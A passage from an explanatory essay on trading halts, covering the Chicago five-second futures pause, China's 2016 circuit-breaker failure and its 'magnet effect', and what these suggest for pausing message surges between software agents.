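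The Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Sellers eased off, buyers came back, and the price steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed. The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, but we can't know what would have happened without it. The pause covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading elsewhere, some at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

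China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. A new rule stopped the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The market closed early on 4 January, the first day the rule applied. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". As prices approached a threshold, investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, which pushed prices closer to it. The gap between 5% and 7% was also small, so after the first halt investors could expect the second soon. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so the rule was probably not the only cause. But a predictable safeguard can produce the rush it is meant to prevent. The five-second pause gave traders far less to fear, because it didn't stop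 them from selling for the rest of the day.

Trading halts are social institutions that exchanges and regulators created to deal with market crashes, not by analogy with immune systems or animal contests. When they work, they do so because every order has to pass through an exchange that can refuse it.

A company that hosts many software agents could pause the messages between them when traffic suddenly surges. It would have to choose carefully what triggers the pause, since an attacker could set it off deliberately. It would also have to let urgent messages through, such as a command to stop a robot. Two defence agents that retaliate against each other across the open internet have no shared host that can pause their messages. Unless their owners or network providers step in, the only limits are the ones built into each agent.
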